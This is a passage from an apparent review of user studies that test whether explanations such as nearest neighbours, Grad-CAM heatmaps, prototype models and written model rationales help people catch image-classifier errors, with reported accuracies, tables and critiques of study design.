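In one of the adversarial pictures, ResNet-34 had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The Grad-CAM map highlighted part of the bird, which is where the evidence would be for either species, so it gave viewers no reason to doubt the label. The nearest neighbours were photographs of real lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern the bee-eater lacks, so viewers could see the mismatch. Similarly, a chameleon mislabelled as a walking stick (a kind of insect) appeared beside actual walking sticks.

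The results partly support this account. When the network was wrong with low confidence, people shown nearest neighbours rejected 88.60% of its ImageNet labels, compared with 78.64% for people shown only the confidence score and 77.57% for people shown Grad-CAM. But people shown Extremal Perturbation, which is also a heatmap, rejected 86.41%. Its narrower highlights may have made some wrong labels look odd, so heatmaps may sometimes expose an error.

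Similar photographs also helped people confirm correct labels that looked doubtful. When the network was right but had low confidence, people accepted 83.93% of its ImageNet labels when they saw nearest neighbours and 75.51% when they saw no explanation. In one example, an obstacle partly hid some African hunting dogs, and close-up photographs of the species let people recognise the visible parts.

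Nearest neighbours had no advantage on medium ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues examined the photographs in this group where people had accepted a network label that was counted as wrong. They judged that about 63% had debatable official labels, so some of the errors people missed were arguably not errors. In one photograph, a spider sat prominently on its web. The network labelled it as the spider, and the neighbours showed very similar scenes, but the official label was "spider web".

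The comparison works only if the viewer can see the difference between the input and the neighbours. When the network labelled an Eskimo dog "malamute", the neighbours were malamutes, which look almost the same to most people. The method makes this worse because it picks the malamutes most similar to the input. If two classes overlap in appearance, it tends to find the examples that make a wrong label most believable.

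The same problem arose with the adversarial dog images. Judging from the published averages, people rejected about 68% of those wrong labels when they saw only the confidence score, and about 58% when they saw nearest neighbours. This also helps to explain why similar photographs led people to repeat the network's mistakes in the bee experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues. Bee species, like dog breeds, are hard for beginners to tell apart, and that difficulty may matter more than whether they have to name the species or only check a label.

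### The same answers at natural frequencies

The balanced sets contain far more errors and awkward cases than ordinary photographs do. To estimate how people would do in practice, Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{b} R_b A_b$$

Here $b$ is one of the six combinations of difficulty and correctness, $R_b$ is its share of the original photographs, and $A_b$ is people's accuracy on it. The next table shows the calculation for dogs, using shares from the study's supplement.

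| Kind of dog photograph | Natural share | Accuracy with confidence only | Accuracy with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, high confidence | 70.93% | 86.67% | 97.46% |
| Right label, medium confidence | 10.45% | 74.07% | 76.92% |
| Right label, low confidence | 1.12% | 64.41% | 60.42% |
| Wrong label, low confidence | 3.20% | 66.96% | 56.00% |
| Wrong label, medium confidence | 9.74% | 32.77% | 24.55% |
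| Wrong label, high confidence | 4.56% | 25.86% | 18.75% |
| Weighted average | | 76.45% | 82.88% |

Nearest neighbours now come first on Dogs, ahead of the AI alone at 81.14%, although they were among the worst explanations on the balanced set. The whole gain comes from images the network labelled correctly. People with nearest neighbours accepted nearly all the labels in the first row, which makes up 71% of the total, but they missed more errors in every row with wrong labels. At these frequencies they would catch about 29% of the network's mistakes, compared with 37% for people who saw only the confidence score. Someone who accepted every label would catch no errors but would still score 82.50%, almost the same as people using nearest neighbours.

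The comparison with the AI alone is also uneven, because the AI-only figure covers all the photographs while the human figures leave out about a fifth of them. The omitted photographs are those with confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. On the kinds of dog photograph that people judged, the AI-only rule would be right on all the easy ones, about half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. That comes to about 84%, slightly more than people achieved with nearest neighbours.

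The case for human help is stronger on ImageNet than on Dogs. Weighted accuracy was 84.79% with the confidence score alone, 88.77% with Grad-CAM and, by the same calculation, about 88.2% with nearest neighbours. The AI alone scored 80.79% on all the photographs and about 84% on the kinds people judged. Even against the higher figure, people with either explanation would lead by four or five points. People probably helped more here than on Dogs because they recognised everyday objects and could correct the network from their own knowledge.

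Weighting also reversed the ranking of Grad-CAM and nearest neighbours on ImageNet. Anyone who claims that one explanation beats another in this study therefore needs to say whether they mean on the balanced images or at natural frequencies.

### Marking the parts that match

A photograph of a similar bird doesn't show a beginner which feathers to compare. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tried to fix this by drawing boxes around matching parts, and they also changed how the classifier works. In the 2021 experiment, ResNet-34 chose its label without using the neighbours, although participants read during training that it had guessed the label "because" of them. The new classifiers choose the label by comparing photographs, so the explanation shows some of the evidence they used.

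The better of the two on birds, CHM-Corr, works as follows:

1. Find the 50 training photographs that are most similar to the new picture as a whole.
2. Divide the new picture into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and find the matching patch in each training photograph for every one of them.
3. Discard the patches that contribute little to the resemblance, and score each photograph by its five most similar pairs of patches.
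4. Rank the 50 photographs by this score and take the most common label among the top 20.
5. Show the person up to five photographs with that label, with boxes around the five pairs of patches in each.

The other classifier, EMD-Corr, finds the pairs by comparing every patch in one picture with every patch in the other. It looks for the overall pairing that minimizes the total weighted difference, $\sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij} f_{ij}$, where $d_{ij}$ is how different patch $i$ is from patch $j$ and $f_{ij}$ is the weight that the pairing gives to them. It then keeps the five pairs with the most weight.

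Nguyen and colleagues tested six groups of about 60 people on CUB birds and another six on ImageNet. Each participant judged 30 labels, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. As a control, two groups on each dataset saw the photographs chosen by the new classifiers with the boxes removed. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Classifier and explanation | CUB birds | ImageNet |
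|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 65.50 | 81.56 |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 64.75 | 75.76 |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 67.64 | 78.87 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes removed | 64.12 | 77.72 |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 69.72 | 77.23 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes removed | 65.72 | 77.56 |

On birds, the boxes added about four percentage points for both classifiers, and both differences were statistically significant. People rejected 53.45% of wrong bird labels with CHM-Corr, compared with 41.22% with no explanation and 33.22% with plain nearest neighbours. But they also accepted fewer right labels with CHM-Corr (85.99%) than with no explanation (89.87%).

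In one example, both the plain nearest-neighbour classifier and CHM-Corr mislabelled a bird of the genus *Sayornis* as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's matches rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CHM-Corr showed more varied photographs, which gave people more reasons to reject the label. They also suspect that some of the boxes marking the matches fell on background or other uninformative areas, which made people doubt the label. If so, the boxes helped partly by showing people that the evidence for the label was weak.

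On ImageNet, by contrast, the boxes made no significant difference, and the group with no explanation did best. This isn't directly comparable with the 2021 experiment, in which nearest neighbours helped on ImageNet, although the two results seem to conflict. Every group in 2021 judged the same network's labels, whereas in 2022 each classifier had its own pictures and its own mistakes, and ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to notice. The cleanest comparison in the table is between the same classifier with and without boxes. CHM-Corr's lead over ResNet-50 on birds could be partly due to the difference in pictures.

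A better explanation can also come with a worse classifier. CHM-Corr labelled 83.27% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 85.83% for ResNet-50. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the overall accuracy if the AI handled the labels it was most confident about and people checked the rest. On birds, the estimate was 86.25% with CHM-Corr and its boxes, and 87.45% with ResNet-50 and no explanation. CHM-Corr's total was lower even though its users improved more on what the AI could do alone, by 0.77 points compared with 0.07 for ResNet-50's users.

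### Letting people redirect the classifier

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) introduces CHM-Corr++, a version of CHM-Corr that lets users choose which image patches it compares. A user who sees it matching patches of sky can select the beak instead on the 7 × 7 grid, and the classifier gives a new label and new matches based on that selection. In the paper's example, CHM-Corr labels a cardinal "summer tanager" when it uses only patches from the body, but gives the correct label when the user adds the beak. The user still has to say whether the original label was right.

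Eighteen people, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether a classifier had labeled CUB bird images correctly. Half of the labels were wrong. Participants were right 72.68% of the time with fixed explanations and 73.57% when they could redirect the classifier, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rejected about 60% of wrong labels either way. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the common assumption that interaction improves decisions.

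People's accuracy depended on how the classifier responded to them. When the original label was right, they decided correctly 90.80% of the time if the label stayed the same and 75.21% if it changed. When the original label was wrong, they rejected it 52.55% of the time if it stayed the same, 62.11% if it changed to another wrong label, and 65.43% if it changed to the right one.

When the label stayed the same for different sets of patches, users apparently took this as a sign that the classifier was right. This is a reasonable guess, but a classifier can repeat a mistake across several sets, and the extra checking then makes the mistake more convincing. The birds were also large and well centred in most photographs, so users had little opportunity to direct the classifier to better patches. Nguyen and colleagues expect the tool to be more useful in cluttered scenes.

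### Explanations in words

Heatmaps and photographs leave people to work out the evidence themselves. A language model can put the evidence into words, but fluent reasons for a wrong label may be harder to resist than a heatmap. Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) tested this on dog breeds in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* Participants judged a classifier's labels using a Grad-CAM heatmap, either alone or with a narrative written by GPT-4o. Each participant used both kinds of help and saw both right and wrong labels.

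The narratives made people more confident, especially when the label was right, but no more accurate overall. They also made people more likely to accept wrong labels. Dog breeds are a difficult case for this kind of text, since a description of a malamute's coat and face will fit an Eskimo dog almost as well. Both conditions included Grad-CAM, so the experiment measures the effect of adding text to a heatmap, not the effect of either compared with no explanation.

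A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and replies in text, can both give an answer and write the reasons for it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings and saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. Some also saw a written explanation. The researchers chose listings for which GPT-5.1 agreed with three car experts 75% of the time.

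Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 2.9 percentage points. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The benefit therefore came mostly from people agreeing more often with a model that was usually right. Even the best group made only 66.9% of decisions correctly, so people would have done better to accept all of the model's advice.

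Mishra and colleagues also tested whether people could use more detail about the model's answer. Half of the participants saw two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. The researchers had selected the listings so that the model was equally accurate whether or not these verdicts agreed. People still took agreement as a reason to accept the final answer, and they made no use of disagreement. With the extra verdicts, they overruled wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% without them.

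### When people cannot see the picture

A blind person who asks a phone app about a photograph cannot compare the answer with the image. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by showing online participants a question and a model's answer and explanation, but not the picture. The main test used 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs. The answers came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small vision-language model, and half were wrong. For each version of the display, 30 participants made a total of 300 judgements, and they could say they were unsure.

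When people had only the explanation to judge by, they accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers. Excluding "unsure" responses, they were right 59.1% of the time, not far above chance. In one of the study's examples, a model's answer is that a photograph was taken at noon, and its explanation refers to the shadows and a clock on a building. The explanation sounds sensible to someone who can't see the photograph, where the clock shows an afternoon time.

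He and colleagues tried to warn people by scoring the explanations. Their first score, visual fidelity, is the share of details in the explanation that a second model confirms when it looks at the picture. Their other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. The version that worked best multiplied the two:

$$S = \frac{v}{K} \times \frac{p_0}{\sum_j p_j}$$

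Here $v$ is the number of confirmed details out of $K$, and $p_j$ is the estimated probability that the explanation implies answer $j$, with $p_0$ for the model's chosen answer. In the clock example, the second model confirms half of the details. The explanation implies "noon" with probability 0.98, but it also implies "afternoon" with probability 0.72, so the second fraction is only 0.57. The combined score is about 0.29, a sign that the reader should be careful.

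People who saw this score were right 70.2% of the time and accepted 45.3% of the wrong answers. A control group that saw random scores accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, ten points fewer than people who saw no score, but also rejected more right answers and was no more accurate overall. About two thirds of the drop in over-reliance could therefore have come from showing any number at all, but accuracy improved only when the score was informative.

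The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations themselves helped, because it compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a score. The second model, GPT-4o, also answered 91.0% of a larger set of the same kind of questions correctly, compared with 69.6% for LLaVA, so a person with access to both could just ask GPT-4o. However, He and colleagues found that smaller checking models produced scores of similar quality, so the method may not need a much stronger model.

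A plausible explanation can mislead an AI judging an answer, just as it can mislead people. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images. They found that ordinary plausible explanations misled the models about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. Checking each detail against the picture, as the visual-fidelity score does, may be safer than asking for an overall verdict.

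Another approach is to compare several answers instead of examining the reasons for one. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) worked with 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI to describe images. Their tool collects three descriptions of a picture from each of three models, then summarises where the nine agree and differ. A summary might describe a chair as "red, pink, or magenta". Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the tool as with a single description.

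This is a large effect for a small study, and the participants were people who would use such a tool. But they also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, and a count of the errors they found does not measure how many true statements they came to doubt. Models can also agree on a mistake, and the summary would then make it look well supported.

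## Picking the correct prediction out of four: the HIVE studies

People who judge one label at a time tend to accept it even when it is wrong. The main task in HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) prevents this by showing participants explanations for four different labels, only one of them correct, so they have to reject three. Kim and colleagues designed HIVE to compare very different kinds of explanation on the same questions. They ran 19 studies, each testing one kind of explanation on one task with 50 online workers.

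### Four kinds of explanation and two tasks

Two of the explanations were heatmaps. Grad-CAM produced one for an ordinary ResNet-50 network. The other came from BagNet, a classifier that scores small regions of the picture separately for each class and picks the class with the highest total, so its heatmap shows the scores that determine its prediction.

The other two came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, classifiers that compare parts of the picture with prototypes. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether the picture contains one prototype, and the result determines which prototype it checks next, until it reaches a species.

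In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with one explanation and rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that the model's prediction was right or wrong. Each person judged ten photographs, and the model was wrong about five of them.

In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four predictions and chose the one they thought was correct. When the model was right, Kim and colleagues used its four highest-scoring classes. When it was wrong, they used its top three and the true class, so one option was always correct.

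Participants did not see the names of the predicted classes. Otherwise, anyone looking at a photograph of a teapot could have picked "teapot" and ignored the explanations. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues tested all four methods on CUB birds. With these precautions, any success probably comes from the explanation, but the task is less realistic because people who use a classifier normally see its label.

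### Judging one explanation

The table shows the percentage of predictions that participants believed in the agreement task.

| Explanation | Birds: right predictions | Birds: wrong predictions | ImageNet: right predictions | ImageNet: wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | – | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | – | – |

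When people saw Grad-CAM explanations for bird images, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they see an explanation supporting it.

However, every participant saw an explanation, so the results can't show that explanations caused people to believe the wrong predictions. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw only a label and a confidence score accepted about 58% of wrong dog labels, similar to the rates for wrong bird labels here. Even with explanations, people in the agreement task believed most of the wrong predictions.

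Kim and colleagues also ran a version that showed people three photographs of the predicted class beside the heatmap. This improved accuracy by 5.3 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 7.1 with BagNet, according to the supplementary material for *HIVE*. The photographs mostly helped people confirm correct predictions. With Grad-CAM on birds, belief in correct predictions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, while belief in incorrect ones fell only from 67.2% to 63.2%.

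### Choosing between four explanations

Someone guessing at random in the distinction task would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues also asked people who saw heatmaps which class they thought the model had predicted. All figures below are percentages.

| Explanation and images | Found the true class, model right | Found the true class, model wrong | Found the model's prediction, model right | Found the model's prediction, model wrong |
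|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2 | 26.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5 | – | – | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8 | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4 | 26.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |

Grad-CAM's 71.2% on birds is the best result, but when the model was wrong, people using it found the true species about as often as they would have by guessing. They could still often tell which species the model had predicted, perhaps partly because Kim and colleagues put the four heatmaps on a common colour scale, so a class with a stronger signal looked hotter.

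Picking the model's top prediction gives the correct answer only when the model is right, so the 71.2% may mostly measure how well people can spot that prediction, which doesn't help them catch errors. Someone who always picked it would average 50% over equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. People averaged 48.8% on birds with Grad-CAM and 38.8% with BagNet.

People identified the class BagNet predicted only half the time when the model was right and less than a third of the time when it was wrong, even though that class has the most strongly coloured heatmap. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar to help people tell those classes apart.

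The distinction task has no results for wrong predictions by ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so it can't show whether prototypes help people notice a mistake. ProtoPNet's explanations took so long to study that Kim and colleagues gave each participant only four questions, all with correct predictions. ProtoTree's ten questions also used only correct predictions.

Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet version with each photograph's true label shown, because some contain several objects. When the model was right, participants' accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell from 30.0% to 27.2% with Grad-CAM and rose from 26.0% to 27.2% with BagNet.

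Kim and colleagues suggest that the label leads people to favour the heatmap that covers the object best, although people's choices in HIVE had little to do with how well a heatmap located the object. The drops could also be due to chance, because individual scores varied widely and each group had only 50 people.

### Seeing the resemblance that the model found

Participants who used prototypes also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

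For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found no significant relationship, with correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch because both correlations are negative, as they would be if the rankings agreed. The reported p-values are also consistent with a calculation over only ten points, which could easily miss a real relationship.

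Participants did seem to understand how the models work. According to the supplementary material, they rated ProtoPNet's prototypes 2.9 out of 4 on average for the species they chose and about 2 for species they rejected. They chose the species whose parts looked most similar to those in the image, as the network does, but they judged similarity differently from the network. They also answered 86.5% of warm-up questions about a simple decision tree for fruit correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees does not explain their poor results with ProtoTree.

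Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested for this mismatch in more models. They compared six prototype classifiers and ACE, a method that finds recurring visual concepts but does not classify images. The images showed birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

Online workers judged whether each prototype showed a sensible reason for naming the object, and whether it resembled the matching region of a new photograph. In a third experiment, they guessed the model's prediction. The table gives the results as percentages.

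| Method | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18 | 42.98 | 92.86 |
| ProtoTree | 89.56 | 34.97 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50 | 40.41 | 96.01 |
| ProtoPool | 61.11 | 31.71 | 48.77 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26 | 35.03 | 89.92 |
| ACE | 53.25 | 30.56 | – |
| SPARROW | 51.79 | 36.74 | 85.40 |

For every method, workers judged fewer than half of the matches similar, even though they found nearly all of TesNet's prototypes acceptable on their own. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier can label a picture correctly despite a poor match, because the picture only needs to be closer to the right class's prototype than to any other. With a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups, TesNet labelled about 88% of the photographs correctly, although the prototypes bore little resemblance to the regions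 they matched.

In the last column, workers correctly guessed 96% of ProtoPNet's predictions, whereas HIVE's participants picked the model's prediction only 54.5% of the time on questions where it was correct. This is probably mainly because the two studies showed people different information. Davoodi and colleagues showed the ten strongest prototypes in order, each with a class number and a relative confidence, so a worker could add up the support for each number without looking at the birds, while Kim and colleagues hid the scores.

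People can apparently follow ProtoPNet's sum when they have the numbers, but can't work out the numbers by looking at the pictures. Anyone checking a prediction needs to be able to judge the pictures, because the model's numbers support its prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

The 96% also comes from a favourable selection of photographs, because Davoodi and colleagues used only those for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. That was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. ProtoPool also shares each prototype between several classes, which makes its support harder to count and probably explains its low score.

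### How much accuracy people would trade for an explanation

At the end of each HIVE study, participants stated how accurate a hypothetical model without explanations would have to be for them to use it instead of the one they had just seen. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds for education, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for self-driving cars.

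These answers are hard to reconcile with how little the explanations had helped. On birds, ResNet-50 was 6.8 points more accurate than BagNet. Participants in BagNet's agreement study asked for an extra 6.8 points in the low-risk case and 12.3 in the high-risk case, according to the supplementary material. By these averages, they would have been undecided between the two models for birdwatching and would have chosen the less accurate one for driving.

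One participant reasoned that without explanations, people have no way to question a model when it is wrong. That is a good reason to want explanations that expose errors, but participants in both tasks missed most of the errors they were shown. The answers were also hypothetical, because nobody had to use the model they said they preferred.

### Objections to the design

Kim and colleagues simplified some of the explanations. They removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores, weights and activation maps, and shuffled its prototypes. ProtoTree takes up to ten steps to reach a species, but participants decided only the last two.

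Colin and colleagues argue that complexity is an important property of an explanation, so simplifying some methods makes the comparison unfair. Davoodi and colleagues add that sorting the prototypes by class and hiding their scores is the opposite of how many of these models work. They also object that the rectangles marking each prototype can include parts of the bird that the network did not match.

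Kim and colleagues made the changes because pilot participants found the full ProtoTree explanation overwhelming, and because the researchers wanted to present each method as favourably as possible. They hid the similarity scores to learn what participants themselves considered similar. These reasons are sensible, but the results apply only to the simplified versions. The full explanations might help people more, since the scores make the model's sum easier to follow, or less, since there is more to take in.

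HIVE also has no group without explanations. Kim and colleagues argue that such a group would have had no basis for choosing, because the class names were hidden, so they compared the results with chance instead. That comparison can show whether an explanation contains any useful information, but not whether it adds anything to the label and confidence score that a user would normally have. A group shown only the four confidence scores would have been a useful control. Its members could easily have picked the class the model scored highest, and so done better than participants given any of the explanations in the table when the model was right.

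Colin and colleagues also doubt that choosing between four predictions is a good general test of explanations. Kim and colleagues point out that they used this task to test four very different methods on two sets of images, and that a later study, by four of the same five researchers, adapted it. This shows that the design is flexible, but not that its scores predict how well people would do in a real job. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is far from real use, and say an ideal study would involve experts such as ornithologists.

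The samples are also small. Each study divided its 50 participants among ten sets of photographs, so only five people saw each set. The margin of error for Grad-CAM's 71.2% on birds is about nine points either way, so many of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance. Larger samples would not have been very expensive, since the Grad-CAM distinction study cost $70.

### Later studies with the same tasks

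*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adapted HIVE to explanations that list named concepts. For example, a bed in the picture might add 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", while a coffee table might subtract 1.5. Participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the resulting totals for four types of scene suggested which one the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example photographs of each scene instead. The study had 125 participants.

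With eight concepts, people's ticks led to the model's prediction 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example photographs. With 32 concepts, the figure was 63.6%, and people took 46 seconds per picture, compared with 17 seconds with eight concepts and 12 with the examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues had chosen pictures for which ticking exactly the concepts present would always give the model's prediction, so the errors came from people missing concepts or ticking ones that weren't there. People recognised 71.7% of the concepts in a picture when the list had eight, but only 56.8% when it had 32.

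*This Looks Like Those* (2023) tested whether one picture is enough to show what a prototype means. A patch of a bird's throat, for example, could stand for its colour, its texture or the shape of the neck. Participants saw explanations for the model's two leading classes and chose the one it had predicted. They were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, no better than guessing, and 62.1% with a version that showed several patches for each prototype. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people to find the region of a photograph that the model had matched to a prototype. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 and 2.1 times higher with its method than with two other methods. Neither task measures whether people notice errors, because the correct answer is whatever the model chose.

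*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) repeated the agreement task with prototypes added to an already trained network, using 60 participants for each set of images. On birds, participants believed 61.1% of correct predictions and 70.6% of wrong ones, so the explanations for wrong predictions were more convincing. On ImageNet, they believed 63.7% of correct predictions and 55.3% of wrong ones.

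These failures may occur because the explanations misrepresent the model. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested this for vision transformers, a newer type of network in which every patch of a picture can exchange information with every other patch. The score attributed to a bird's head may therefore depend partly on its wings. The paper's own classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately. Its scores for the parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effect of removing them, compared with at most 0.34 for earlier part-based models.

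In a pilot study, 33 people used IsoPartFormer, two of the earlier models and Grad-CAM in both HIVE tasks. The last column below averages participants' accuracy on correct and incorrect predictions, so guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Distinction: model right | Distinction: model wrong | Agreement: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 57.1 | 30.0 | 53.4 |
| ProtoViT | 54.0 | 24.5 | 54.7 |
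| Grad-CAM | 49.0 | 32.0 | 64.6 |
| PDiscoFormer | 30.0 | 20.4 | 50.8 |

IsoPartFormer's scores were far more faithful than those of ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer, but the accuracy of people using it was still close to chance when the model was wrong. In the agreement task, they did no better than people using ProtoViT. They did best at predicting the model's choice, with 51.5% correct, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT and 38.4% for Grad-CAM.

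Grad-CAM's results in the pilot differ considerably from its results in HIVE, where people using it averaged 52.6% in the agreement task on birds and found the true species 71.2% of the time when the model was right. The pilot had only 99 answers per method in each task, and Tomczyk and colleagues are running a larger study that may change the ranking of the methods.

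## Predicting what the model will say, including when it is wrong

Someone who understands how a classifier works should be able to predict its labels, including the wrong ones. Forward simulation tests this. When the model is right, people can often predict its label just by recognising the object. Correctly predicting its mistakes is therefore better evidence that an explanation has taught them something about the model.

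### Guessing which wrong label the model gave

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only ImageNet photographs that a network with 78.67% accuracy had mislabelled. Crowd workers saw each photograph with its correct label, read that an algorithm had misidentified it, and tried to pick the algorithm's label from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some workers also saw five heatmaps: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from Extremal Perturbation, which kept 20%, 40% or 50% of the pixels.

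In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with the heatmaps and 81% without. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most of the workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and assigned each worker to only one. Accuracy was again lower with the heatmaps (63% versus 73%), and the difference was statistically significant.

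Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the likely cause of the error. The table gives the results of the second experiment.

| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Correct with heatmaps | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two objects look similar | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| The network labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
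| The network relied on the object's usual surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The official label may be wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Only the drops for similar objects and usual surroundings were significant. Similar objects made up more than half of the photographs and accounted for almost all of the overall difference. The questions about similar objects were probably easy to answer without knowing anything about the network, because only one of the five labels was likely to resemble the object. Workers who tried to use the heatmaps may have overlooked this simple clue.

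That can't fully explain the result for surroundings. In one of these photographs, the network labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible. Workers did worse on such errors with heatmaps, even though a heatmap ought to help by highlighting the background. This result comes from only 18 photographs. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be inaccurate, hard to use, or especially poor when the classifier is wrong. They also acknowledge that showing several kinds of map together may have made each less effective.

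### Expecting the model to agree

Shen and Huang's workers knew that the network was wrong. People who don't know this tend to expect the network to choose the label they would choose. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They asked 631 people which of two labels ResNet-50 had given a photograph. The network was wrong about two thirds of the photographs.

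Without an explanation, people predicted 85.3% of the network's correct labels but only 32.5% of its wrong ones. The more familiar the objects were, the more strongly people expected the network to be right. Another group saw heatmaps and two example photographs of each class, which the researchers had selected to be helpful. This group predicted 78.9% of the correct labels and 44.0% of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 49.8% for the group without an explanation.

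Some of this gain came from people becoming more doubtful in general, which helped because most of the labels were wrong. Even with the full explanation, people predicted the network's errors less often than they would have by tossing a coin.

Heatmaps helped people predict the network's label when it was wrong, but made their predictions worse when it was correct. Helpful examples improved predictions of correct labels, especially for unfamiliar objects, but did not significantly help with wrong ones. In one trial, the network had labelled a barn "flagpole", and the heatmap gave more weight to the weather vane than to the building. Someone who knows what barns look like can recognise this as a sign that the label may be wrong.

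Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula. They propose that people compare a heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves for each possible label:

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\, \exp\{-\lambda\,[1 - \text{sim}(e, e_c)]\}$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of people who expect label $c$ for picture $x$ without seeing the heatmap $e$, and $e_c$ is the average of the areas that other people outlined as important for label $c$. The term $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of the two maps, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly a mismatch counts against a label.

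For example, suppose 70% of people expect "toaster" and 30% expect "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.4 to the outlines for the toaster and 0.8 to those for the quill. If $\lambda$ is 4, the weights are $0.7 \times e^{-2.4} = 0.064$ and $0.3 \times e^{-0.8} = 0.135$, so about 68% of people should now expect "quill".

The experiment used 89 photographs and two groups of people, 41 who didn't see heatmaps and 46 who did. Heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, and lowered it by about three when the network was right. For individual photographs, the formula's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86, although the researchers fitted $\lambda$ to the same data. In a cross-validated comparison, the full formula also did better than one that ignored the heatmaps.

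If the theory is right, a heatmap helps when it resembles the one people would draw to explain the network's label. A heatmap that accurately shows the network using a feature people wouldn't expect could therefore mislead them. In this experiment, heatmaps made people's predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs.

### Hiding the explanation during the test

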